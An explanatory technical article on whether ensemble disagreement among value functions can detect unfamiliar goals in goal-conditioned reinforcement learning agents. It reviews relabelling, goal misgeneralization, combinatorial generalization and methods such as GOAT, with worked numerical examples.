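# Ensemble disagreement as a detector of unfamiliar goals in goal-conditioned agents

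## Goal-conditioned agents, ensembles and the detection task

A goal-conditioned agent is a machine-learning system that chooses its actions based on two inputs, a goal and a description of its current situation. The goal might be a position on a map, a picture of a tidy table, or a sentence such as "pick up the butter". An agent that takes its goals in words is called an instruction-conditioned agent. Since the goal is an input, a user can supply one that the training data never covered. The agent will still act on it, often with no outward sign of a problem.

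Ensemble disagreement is a proposed safeguard for agents given unfamiliar goals. A goal is unfamiliar if the training data cover it poorly or not at all in the state where the agent receives it. Developers train several models for the same task, give them all the same state and goal, and treat a wide spread in their outputs as a warning that the goal is unfamiliar. Few studies test this safeguard directly. Much of the work on disagreement among goal-conditioned models uses it for other purposes, such as choosing which goals to train on next.

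### Goals as inputs

A goal-conditioned agent's policy, π(a|s,g), is the probability that it takes action a in state s when the goal is g. Two value functions usually accompany the policy. V(s,g) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy towards g. Q(s,a,g) is the expected total if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. In both, a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

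*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced single networks that estimate such values across both states and goals. An agent meets only a small subset of the possible combinations of state and goal, and the hope was that the network would generalize to the rest. In one experiment, in a maze of four rooms, a network trained on goals in three rooms could also steer the agent to goals in the fourth. An agent can therefore be capable of reaching a goal that is new to it, which complicates the use of novelty as a sign of danger.

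The usual reward is sparse: the agent gets something for reaching the goal and nothing for getting closer. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, define it as 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, with the agent able to collect it only once. In a world without randomness the best achievable value is then γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest path from s to g. With γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. A value function of this kind is really a distance in disguise. (Many implementations, including the one that Park and colleagues run in practice, charge −1 per step until the goal instead. The numbers change but nearer goals still score higher.)

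The agent does not know d. It learns values one step at a time through the Bellman update, which moves the value of a state towards the reward there plus γ times the value of the next state. After a step from s to s′, the target for V(s,g) is r + γV(s′,g). Suppose the goal is three cells ahead in a corridor and the network's estimate for the agent's cell is 0.5. The agent moves one cell forward and earns no reward, and the estimate for the new cell is 0.81. The target for the first cell is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. With a learning rate of 0.1, training closes a tenth of the 0.229 gap and raises the first cell's estimate to about 0.523. No state follows the goal, so the target there is the reward alone, 1. Over many updates, the values of the cells leading back from the goal approach 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. Updates for Q work the same way, except that the target uses the value of the best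 next action, or of the action the policy would take.

The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, which researchers call "bootstrapping" (a different idea from the bootstrapped ensembles described below). Observed rewards are therefore the only thing tying the estimates to the world. If no training step used a certain goal, no update computed a target for it, and the network's value for that goal comes only from its fit to other goals.

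When rewards are sparse, an agent that never reaches its goal learns almost nothing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a string of n bits that the agent must turn into a target string by flipping one bit at a time. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an agent flipping at random will almost never hit the target. But a failed episode still shows how to reach the states the agent did reach, and hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn from this. The algorithm stores each step of an episode with its original goal, then stores it again with a goal the agent did reach, such as the final state, and recomputes the reward to match. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds, provided the learning algorithm can learn from actions chosen for a different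 goal. A standard Q-learning network solved the bit puzzle only up to 13 bits without relabelling, and up to 50 with it.

Because of relabelling, much of the agent's training data depends on where it has been. In the formulation of *GCHR* (2025), the replacement goals for a step come from the states that the agent visited between that step and the end of the episode. The training set therefore includes many pairs (s,g) where the agent once travelled from s to g. A goal can be familiar from one side of a building and unfamiliar from the other, so familiarity depends on the starting state as well as the goal.

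### When the agent misreads its goal

An agent given a goal as input may not use it as intended, or at all. *LangForce* (2026) compared a robot model trained with instructions to one that saw only the camera image. Over 24 simulated tasks, the model with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the model without them 44.6%. The training and test scenes were so alike that the image alone was nearly enough to identify the task. Errors appear when the image and the instruction no longer match. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) took six instruction-conditioned robot models and swapped the requested object with another one on the table. Five of the six closed the gripper almost exclusively at the spot where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth reached the object in 42 of 200 episodes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise found that its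 baseline model followed a visual cue when the cue conflicted with the instruction. A detector would have to catch this kind of error, a directed movement to the wrong place, before the gripper closes.

Competent pursuit of a wrong goal that matched the intended one during training is called goal misgeneralization. The standard illustration comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end, still dodging capably. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. (The CoinRun agent had no goal input. Its goal existed only in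 the reward.)

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring out the right behaviour. This condition is hard to check, but some evidence suggests that the sixth robot model meets it. Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route from the instruction to that model's action computation, leaving only the route through the image. Without retraining, reaches to the moved object rose from 29 to 64 in 200 episodes under a stricter count of successes, so at least part of the ability was already there.

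Shah and colleagues also explain how such errors arise, which gives a reason to try ensembles. Two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new inputs. Which one a training run arrives at depends on inductive bias (whatever makes training more likely to produce one function than another when both fit the data) and on chance, such as the random starting weights. When chance decides, repeated training should produce models that interpret the new goal differently, and comparing them will expose the problem. Comparison won't reveal the problem if inductive bias leads all the models to make the same mistake.

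### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained for the same task. The most common kind in deep learning is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed for ordinary prediction problems in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Every member has the same architecture and trains on the whole dataset. Members differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. The recommended default is five members.

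In a bootstrapped ensemble, each member also gets its own version of the data, made by drawing N items at random with replacement from a dataset of N items. Some items appear repeatedly and others never. The chance that a particular item never appears is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 0.37 for large N, so a member sees roughly 63% of the distinct items. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to Q-functions to make an agent explore better. Its ensemble members share most of one network and branch into separate outputs at the end. Each output computes its Bellman targets from its own earlier estimates, which lets small initial differences grow over training. Despite the name "bootstrapped", the paper's Atari experiments skipped the resampling to save computation.

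*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives a way to distinguish the two designs. Part of the uncertainty in a trained model comes from randomness in the training procedure, and part comes from which data happened to be collected. A deep ensemble varies only the training randomness, while resampling is meant to approximate the variation in the data as well.

An ensemble is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or real ambiguity, and more data would not reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put both at fifty-fifty, but they can look up the word in a dictionary,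 while no reference work will tell them how the coin will land.

The coin-tosser and the traveller also show why disagreement might separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Five networks trained on thousands of tosses of a fair coin will all give heads a probability of about 50%, so they agree even though each is unsure of the next toss. Five networks that have never seen the traveller's word have no data to constrain their answers, so they may well disagree. An agent told to fetch "the cup" in a room with two identical cups is like the coin-tosser, while one sent to a cellar that its training never included is like the traveller without a dictionary. A detector of unfamiliar goals should respond to the cellar. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) measures the spread of several goal-conditioned Q-functions as epistemic uncertainty, but uses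 it to pick training goals at the edge of the agent's ability rather than to flag unfamiliar ones.

Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two situations. All the training data come from the first, where outcomes are fair coin flips. A hidden bit fixes the outcome in the second and leaves no trace in the first. Unlimited data from the first situation therefore provide no information about the second, but a single observation of the second would reveal its outcome. Unfamiliar goals can easily be like this. Another million episodes with the old goals may teach the agent nothing about the new one, while a handful with the new goal may teach it a great deal. Young also proves that under some training conditions ensemble disagreement shrinks to zero while epistemic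 uncertainty does not change, so disagreement is at best a proxy for that uncertainty and can be a poor one.

### Stopping, asking and scoring the detector

To detect unfamiliar goals, the agent computes a score for a state s and a goal g, such as the spread of the ensemble members' value estimates. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent stops or asks a person for help; otherwise it acts. It can run this check once, before its first move, or repeat it at every step, since a goal that was familiar from the starting state may become unfamiliar after a few wrong moves. Classifiers with a "reject option", which Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace back to 1970, similarly withhold a prediction when they are too uncertain. Knowing the reason for the uncertainty is useful in such systems.

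Evaluating a detector requires labelled cases. An experimenter can label each pair by whether the training data covered it or by whether the agent went on to fail. The agent could reach the goals in the maze's fourth room even though they were new, so an alarm there would be correct under the first labelling and a false alarm under the second.

Detectors are usually graded by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar case higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a detector scores seven goals as follows.

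| Score | Goal | Familiar goals with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | unfamiliar | 4 |
| 0.7 | familiar | |
| 0.6 | unfamiliar | 3 |
| 0.4 | familiar | |
| 0.3 | unfamiliar | 2 |
| 0.2 | familiar | |
| 0.1 | familiar | |

Three unfamiliar and four familiar goals make twelve pairs. The detector orders 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the goals, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it. It also doesn't depend on a threshold, but the agent needs one to decide when to stop. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would stop for two of the three unfamiliar goals and one familiar goal. At 0.25, it would stop for all three unfamiliar goals but also for half of the familiar ones.

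## What makes a goal unfamiliar

A goal can be unfamiliar because training contained little that resembles it, or because training did not determine how the agent should pursue it. The two often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but a detector built to find one can miss the other.

### Coverage and underdetermination

The first sense is a lack of coverage, which is defined without reference to the model. Let P be the distribution of the state–goal pairs used in training, including relabelled ones. Choose a distance between pairs, a radius r and a small threshold ε. A pair (s,g) is uncovered if the pairs within distance r of it have total probability below ε under P.

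Whether a goal counts as unfamiliar depends heavily on the choice of distance. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives a toy problem with two input features, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, in which only the sign of the first affects the label. In the input (1, 1000), the second feature is a thousand standard deviations from its mean but has no effect on the label, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag the input. Goals can also have irrelevant features, such as the time of day in a photograph of a tidy table. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that probability density depends on the coordinates used to describe the input, so rescaling can change which pairs look rare even when the data stay the same.

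The second sense, underdetermination, applies Shah and colleagues' account of misgeneralization to a single pair (s,g). A network's possible weight settings define a family of functions, which can be policies or value functions. The pair is underdetermined if two functions in the family fit the training data equally well, within a small tolerance, but differ at (s,g).

The tolerance is there to cover cases like one of Shah and colleagues' experiments. An agent in a grid world earned a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, and it could pick up shields for protection. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training data contained enough information to distinguish the two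 goals, since only apples had earned rewards. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in training, which was enough for the agent to learn that preference.

The idea predates deep learning. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) applies it to yes-or-no classification without noise. The paper's "region of uncertainty" contains every point on which two classifiers from a given family disagree although both fit all the training examples. Unlike coverage, this definition guarantees that every mistake by a classifier that fits the examples lies in the region, provided the true rule is in the family. The true rule then fits the examples too, and a mistake is a disagreement with it.

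Whether a pair is underdetermined depends on the family of functions being considered. If the family contains every possible function, any pair missing from the training data is underdetermined, and the two senses of "unfamiliar" nearly coincide. If it contains only straight lines, two exact data points determine the answer everywhere, even far from the data. Neural networks can represent a wide range of functions, but training favours some of them, so in practice the relevant family is the set of functions that training might plausibly produce.

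### Seven test cases

Suppose that a household robot has learned from recorded demonstrations.

| Goal | Example | Covered? | Determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position outside the trained region | All training goals were in the north of a hall, and this one is in the south | No | Only if the family is narrow |
| Familiar state and familiar goal, never seen together | The robot has gone from kitchen to hall and from hall to attic, never from kitchen to attic | No | Depends on how the model combines states and goals |
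| Familiar instruction without its objects | "Pick up the butter", with no butter on the table | No | No |
| New wording, old meaning | "Grab the butter" | By meaning yes, by wording perhaps not | Yes, if the model treats the phrases as synonyms |
| Similar wording, reversed meaning | "Don't pick up the butter" | By wording yes | No, unless training included the contrast |
| Features that always occurred together | The butter always stood on the left and is now on the right | Yes, if the distance gives position little weight | No |
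| Impossible goal | A point inside a wall | Perhaps, if there are training goals close by on either side | No, unless the agent has practised failing at it |

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, tested goals outside the trained region. The training trajectories and goals lay mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals on the full circle and on another of radius 20. The best policy simply heads straight for the goal. Plain imitation of clean expert data generalized well to the new goals. A more pessimistic method, which marks down actions that the data do not support, stayed in the upper half when trained on the same data. The test goals were equally uncovered for both methods, so the data alone did not fix what an agent would do there. (The two methods have different training objectives,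 so this does not show that members of one ensemble would split in the same way.)

A detector that measures novelty by wording may wrongly flag "grab the butter" and miss "don't pick up the butter". If no training instruction contained "don't", a policy that ignores the word fits the demonstrations as well as one that obeys it. Similarly, when the butter is missing, the demonstrations are consistent with reaching for its usual place, taking the nearest yellow object or staying still. If the instruction and the table are each familiar, a detector that checks them separately will not flag the combination.

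Features that have always occurred together cause trouble only once they separate, as they did when the coin moved in CoinRun. "Go to the butter" and "go to the left" produce the same movement while the butter is on the left, but different movements when it is elsewhere. Whether an instruction is underdetermined therefore depends on the scene.

An impossible goal can be familiar. If an agent has spent thousands of episodes failing to reach a point inside a wall, and has stored those failures under the original goal, the data cover that goal and determine its value, which is 0. By contrast, *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) studies a training scheme in which every goal is a state that the same trajectory reached later. Such data contain no impossible goals, so they give no example of how to respond to one.

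### State–goal pairs never seen together

The most studied case is a familiar state paired with a familiar goal when the two never appeared together in training. Ghugare and colleagues call success on such pairs combinatorial generalization. They define it by the difference in the agent's performance between two distributions of state-goal pairs. Training pairs come from trajectories that each follow a single data-collecting policy, while test pairs come from a policy that blends all the data-collecting policies at every step.

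The simplest example has five states. One policy moves right twice, from A through C to D, and the other moves up twice, from B through C to E. An agent can get from B to D by going up and then right, but no trajectory from either policy will contain both B and D, however much data is collected.

Of ten transformer policies trained on a small world of this kind with different random seeds, three made the new trip and seven failed. None had learned to combine state and goal. The successful runs moved up from the starting state whatever the goal was, and the failed ones moved right for that goal whatever the state was. Both rules fit the training data, so the data did not determine the correct move for this combination of state and goal. By simple counting, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs would disagree about the first move. Five runs drawn at random from the ten would all choose the wrong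 move one time in twelve.

In a variant where the right move from the starting state depended on the goal, all ten runs failed. In a seven-state world where ignoring the goal happened to work, all ten succeeded. The start and goal were never together in any of these datasets, so coverage was equally absent in each, but the runs split in only one of them. (The study recorded success rather than disagreement, though runs that all fail have little room to differ when there are only two actions.)

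The problem persists in larger worlds. Ghugare and colleagues collected maze data in which each policy kept to its own region, with small overlaps, then tested trips between regions. Two imitation-based methods struggled, and giving one of them ten times as much data barely helped. A different kind of relabelling replaced some training goals with states from later in another trajectory that passed close to the original goal. This improved one of the methods on five of six mazes without any new experience, so the agent's existing data already contained much of what it needed.

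Bellman updates can join trajectories without such relabelling, since they pass value back through any state that two trajectories share. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) tested the limits of this with an agent that carries boxes around a 6×6 grid. The agent was trained to move boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter, then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. A Q-learning agent had a near-perfect success rate on the test with one box and 0% with four. It failed partly because it sometimes took a box to the final quarter too early, which created an arrangement that never occurred in training. In a second task, test episodes stayed within familiar states. Most methods, including some without Bellman updates, then did nearly as well in testing as in training, and larger value networks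 narrowed the gap further.

Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, trained simulated robots on maze trajectories of at most four cells and tested them on longer routes. With a four-legged robot, plain imitation succeeded 45% of the time in a medium maze and 3% in a large one. Adding an objective that trains the network to predict its own internal representation of later states raised success to 58% in the medium maze and 19% in the large one, although no method reached the distant goals in a giant maze. The extra objective changed the inductive bias while the training trajectories stayed the same.

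Data can determine the value of a start-goal pair that they do not cover. Suppose, for example, every route from a set of starts to a set of goals passes through one door. With γ = 0.9, the value of a trip is 0.9 raised to the number of steps before the door, times 0.9 raised to the number of steps after it.

| | Goal 1 step past the door | Goal 2 steps past the door |
|---|---|---|
| Start 1 step before the door | 0.81 | 0.729 |
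| Start 2 steps before the door | 0.729 | never seen |

If the model can only represent values as a start factor times a goal factor, the missing entry must be 0.729 × 0.729 / 0.81 = 0.6561, which is the correct value, 0.9⁴. If the model can add two such products, any number for the missing entry fits the data. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, prove much more general results for models in which each input has a list of features and the output is a sum of products. Roughly, they require that every feature that matters in the missing block also appears in a block that the data cover fully. Otherwise, the data don't uniquely determine the missing entries.

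*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action, rather than goal-conditioned policies. Each new task kept the individual features of states and actions within their training ranges but combined them in ways that were rare in training. When the models received the true state instead of an image, planning held up in tasks with only free movement but got worse in tasks that involved contact with objects, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. Nam and colleagues' explanation is that without contact, a model can learn the effect of each feature separately and recombine them, whereas when a gripper touches a block, the effect of an action depends on the gripper and the block together.

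### Difficulty, ambiguity and failure

Unfamiliarity is different from difficulty, so even a goal one step away may be unfamiliar. With γ = 0.9, a goal fifty steps away has a value of about 0.005, but if the agent has made the trip many times, the goal is familiar and the low estimate is well founded.

Ambiguity is a separate case. Li and colleagues studied ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, many of which show several objects and so have several correct labels. Classifiers were more uncertain about these photographs than about the others, and this uncertainty did little to distinguish them from photographs of objects outside the training categories, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The study measured the uncertainty of single classifiers, and an ensemble's disagreement could stay low on such photographs, as it does for coin tosses. Disagreement between policies is harder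 to interpret, because two policies may choose different routes of equal length around a table. Under the definition above, the pair is underdetermined, even though both policies are right.

An agent won't necessarily fail at an unfamiliar goal, as the maze's fourth room and three of the ten transformer runs showed. Familiarity doesn't guarantee success either, since a robot with a worn gripper may drop butter it has picked up a thousand times. Predicting failure therefore requires knowing about the gripper as well as the training data.

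### What density and disagreement can detect

Ensemble disagreement is meant to measure how far the data leave a value undetermined, whereas density estimates are meant to measure how well the data cover a state–goal pair. Yang and colleagues wanted to give rare pairs more weight in training, but density is hard to estimate when states and goals have many dimensions, so they used the spread of several Q-functions instead. Their justification is that in tabular problems, where every entry is learned separately, the spread of a bootstrapped ensemble is roughly proportional to one over the density. A table does not generalize, so the value of an entry without data is undetermined. The link between spread and density is weaker for networks because they generalize from other pairs.

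Li and colleagues use this to argue against using epistemic uncertainty to detect new inputs. With unlimited training data, only one setting of the weights remains plausible and the uncertainty disappears, but inputs unlike the training data still exist. They showed this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks whose final layer had a distribution over its weights. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and the classifier became worse at detecting other kinds of image. The distribution covered only a single linear layer on fixed features, a much narrower family of models than a deep ensemble draws on.

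The objection is decisive if the aim is to detect a lack of coverage, but not if it is to detect underdetermination, because then uncertainty should vanish once only one function in the family fits the data. That function may still be wrong. Cohn and colleagues' guarantee holds only when the family contains the true rule, and a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" has no correct answer for an airplane.

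Even when the guarantee holds, someone has to find the region of uncertainty. Cohn and colleagues warn against using a single network's low confidence to find it, because training tends to produce sharp boundaries and confident outputs even where the data don't determine the answer. An ensemble compares several functions that fit the data, but it detects an underdetermined goal only if its few members happen to disagree on that goal.

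## Disagreement between goal-conditioned value functions

Researchers have used ensembles of value functions to weight training data, choose practice goals, plan routes and steer agents away from uncertain actions. None of the studies described here reports how often disagreement detects an unfamiliar goal, so their results are only indirect evidence about detection.

### Computing the score

The usual score is the standard deviation of the members' values for the action that the agent would take. For N members,

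D(s,g) = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s, π(s,g), g) − Q̄(s,g))² ],

where π(s,g) is the policy's action and Q̄(s,g) is the average of the members' values. Yang and colleagues use this formula in GOAT, their method for training goal-conditioned agents on a fixed dataset.

All members evaluate the same action from a single policy. The score therefore reflects uncertainty about how well that action will turn out, and gives little information about whether another action would be better. Two members may value a move at 0.9 and 0.3 yet both rank it above every alternative. They may also give it the same value but rank different alternatives highest, which a comparison of several policies could reveal.

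The disagreement score is in units of reward, so it depends on how the designer defined the reward. If a goal d steps away has value γ^d, the score for distant goals is close to zero. The example below uses γ = 0.9 and three ensemble members whose values imply the following distances.

| Implied distances | Values | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 steps | 0.81, 0.729, 0.656 | 0.063 |
| 40, 50 and 60 steps | 0.0148, 0.0052, 0.0018 | 0.0055 |

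The members' distance estimates differ ten times as much for the second goal, yet its score is less than a tenth as large. Converting each value back into a distance before taking the standard deviation would reverse the order, with scores of 0.8 and 8.2 steps. If each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the value is minus the distance, so no conversion is needed.

### How errors pass through Bellman targets

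Because Bellman targets reuse a network's own estimates, an error about one state spreads to the states that lead to it. Disagreement between ensemble members can spread the same way, depending on whether each member learns from its own estimates or all members learn from a shared one.

Suppose a robot's training data cover room A well and room B poorly, and its route from A to the goal goes through B. B is one step from A, each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting.

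| | Value at B | Target at A, own estimates | Target at A, shared average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | −10 | −11 | −21 |
| Member 2 | −20 | −21 | −21 |
| Member 3 | −30 | −31 | −21 |
| Disagreement | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0 |

If each member trains on its own targets, the members disagree about A as much as about B. A shared target makes them all learn −21 for A, which removes their disagreement there even though the route through B is as uncertain as before. A detector that runs before the first move needs disagreement about later states to propagate back to the starting state, because the unfamiliar stretch may lie far ahead. Discounting weakens this disagreement. With γ = 0.98, the value GOAT uses, disagreement about a state 50 steps ahead shrinks to 0.98^50, or about 36%, of its original size.

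Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compared the two designs for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Such agents tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, and a common remedy is to subtract the ensemble's disagreement from its average value. In one design, each member learns from its own targets and the disagreement is subtracted only at the end, while in the other, the subtraction is built into a target that all the members share.

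A small example shows what independent members can do. An agent moves along a line from −1 to 1 and earns a reward whenever it lands at 0.75 or beyond. Ghasemipour and colleagues deleted all the data from the middle, between −0.33 and 0.33, then estimated the value of always moving 0.1 to the right. An agent starting to the right of the gap never enters it, so its value should be fairly certain. An agent starting to the left must cross the gap, so its value should be uncertain even where there is plenty of data. An ensemble of 64 networks with their own targets produced this pattern. (In this example, two kinds of pessimistic shared target also gave reasonable lower estimates of the value.)

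The difference between the designs is clearest in the limit of infinitely wide networks, where Ghasemipour and colleagues could calculate the ensemble's spread exactly. Let eᵢ be the list of errors that member i's random starting weights leave in its estimates for the next states. Let the matrix C describe how the network generalizes from the state–action pairs in the data to those next states. Repeated Bellman updates multiply errors by M = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, with one term for each further step back. The amounts that the two designs subtract from the average value are then

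- own targets: √E[(M eᵢ)²]
- shared targets: M √E[eᵢ²]

where E is the average over members and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. With their own targets, the members pass their errors back along the route before anyone measures the spread. With shared targets, the spread comes first. The members' final disagreement is then just √E[eᵢ²], however many rounds of updates they go through, so it reflects only the last step of generalization and none of the uncertainty further along the route.

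Another flaw of shared targets is that the correction meant to lower uncertain values can raise them instead. A square root is never negative, but M can have negative entries, so the amount subtracted can be negative. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 random simulations with linear models and found 221 in which this happened for at least one state–action pair, after excluding runs where the updates could diverge.

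The choice between independent and shared targets also mattered in larger tasks. In one set of tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to get from one corner of a maze to the opposite one, using recordings of arbitrary runs through the maze. In the largest mazes, agents trained with independent targets scored about 72 out of 100 with 64 ensemble members and 47 to 58 with four. Agents trained with pessimistic shared targets failed completely in the mazes with both ensemble sizes, although the code differed by only two lines. On simpler walking tasks, four members that shared their lowest estimate as a target did about as well as four independent ones. These value functions had no goal input, and the scores measure the agents' performance, so they don't show whether disagreement was high where it should have been.

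Members can also lose their independence through their architecture. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried an ensemble that needed less compute because its members shared most of one network, as those of Osband and colleagues do. In the mazes it failed under most settings, as did two other compute-saving designs. Even when members had separate networks, disagreement was sensitive to technical choices. In the line example, one standard way of scaling the weights made disagreement collapse as the networks grew from 32 to 32,768 units wide, while another preserved the pattern at every width.

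GOAT and Value Disagreement Sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues use to choose practice goals, both give each ensemble member its own targets. In Value Disagreement Sampling, each member also draws its own random batches of stored experience, but the members share a policy, so they all evaluate the same behaviour.

### Disagreement as a sign of sparse data

GOAT uses high disagreement as a proxy for low data density. The reasoning starts from a bound on how badly an agent can do on new goals, which includes the difference between the training and test distributions of state–goal pairs. If the designer knows nothing about the test goals, a uniform training distribution minimizes the worst case. Weighting each pair by the inverse of its density would produce that distribution, and Yang and colleagues use disagreement in place of the inverse density.

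They first rescale disagreement to run from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest recent scores. If D′ is the rescaled score, the training weight is

u = min(1, tanh(wD′) + 0.5),

where w is a setting tuned for each group of tasks. The weight is 0.5 for the pairs with the least disagreement and can't exceed 1. With w = 2, every pair with a rescaled score above about 0.27 gets full weight. In effect the method reduces the influence of pairs on which the members already agree, by up to half. The authors found no single value of w that worked well across tasks.

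For their claim that disagreement is roughly proportional to one over the density, Yang and colleagues cite Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Bai and colleagues do use the phrase "reciprocal-count", but their formula has a square root:

D ≈ 1/√(n + λ),

where n is the number of times a state–action pair appears in the data and λ is a positive constant that reflects how uncertain the value was beforehand.

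The square root follows from basic statistics. If each observation of a value has random noise with a variance of 1, the average of n observations has a variance of 1/n and a standard deviation of 1/√n. Bai and colleagues derive their version by giving each entry in a table a prior variance of 1/λ. Each observation adds 1 to the precision, which is one over the variance, so after n observations the variance is 1/(n + λ) and the standard deviation is 1/√(n + λ). The table compares the two formulas with λ = 1.

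| Observations | 1/√(n + 1) | 1/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

This does not affect a detector's AUROC, because both formulas rank the pairs in the same order, but it does matter for GOAT's aim of a uniform distribution. If one pair appears 400 times and another appears 4 times, weights of 1/n give both the same total influence. Weights of 1/√n give totals of 400/20 = 20 and 4/2 = 2, so the common pair still counts ten times as much. GOAT's actual weights lie between 0.5 and 1, so the common pair counts at least fifty times as much. The method therefore works without coming close to the uniform distribution in the theory.

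The formula also makes two assumptions that often fail for a goal-conditioned agent. It takes the value of the next state as given, so it omits the disagreement that Bellman updates carry back from further along the route. It also assumes noisy outcomes, but a maze without randomness has no noise to average away. Disagreement falls there because updates move the members towards the same target. If two members start with different values and both move a tenth of the way towards the same fixed target at each update, the gap between them shrinks to 0.9^n of its original size after n updates. That is 35% after 10 updates and 0.5% after 50, a much faster decline than 1/√n.

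Bai and colleagues trained ten networks on 60 points in a plane and found that disagreement rose smoothly with distance from the points. In a simulated walking task, they took states from the dataset and varied the action. Disagreement was lowest for the recorded actions, slightly higher when they added a little noise, and much higher for very noisy or random actions. The states in this test were all familiar, and there were no goals. The training method also deliberately exposed the networks to actions outside the dataset, so the result may not carry over to networks trained only on recorded data.

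The most direct check for goals is a map that Yang and colleagues made in their two-dimensional world. They fixed the agent's starting point at the centre of a square and computed the reciprocal of the disagreement among five value functions for goals on a grid, from −10 to 10 in steps of 1 along each axis. The reciprocal was higher near places that the training trajectories had reached, as the density interpretation predicts. They judged the match by eye and reported no correlation or detection rate, and the map covers only one starting state.

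Most of their evidence concerns training. They built 26 tasks for a simulated robot arm or hand, 17 of which had goals absent from the training data. In one group, the arm had learned to push a box on the right side of a table, and the tests moved the box, its target or both to the left. Weighting the training data by disagreement raised average success on the 17 tasks by 4.5 percentage points to 67.9%. But the weights applied only to pairs in the training data, and the method never scored the unseen goals in these tests. The gain shows that disagreement can help choose which data to emphasize in training, but it does not show that disagreement is higher for unseen goals.

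The number of members had no simple effect.

| Members | Success on unseen goals |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 67.9% |
| 7 | 65.3% |

Success on familiar goals stayed between 90.3% and 90.6% throughout. GOAT also uses the average of the members' values to decide which actions to imitate, so changing the size of the ensemble affects more than the disagreement score. These figures can't show how many members a detector needs.

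Yang and colleagues also replaced disagreement with a novelty score from random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the outputs of another with fixed random weights. The predicting network's errors tend to be larger on inputs unlike the training data. This version reached 66.0% on the unseen goals, not far below the ensemble's 67.9%. The novelty score does not estimate future reward, so its success fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from emphasizing rare data.

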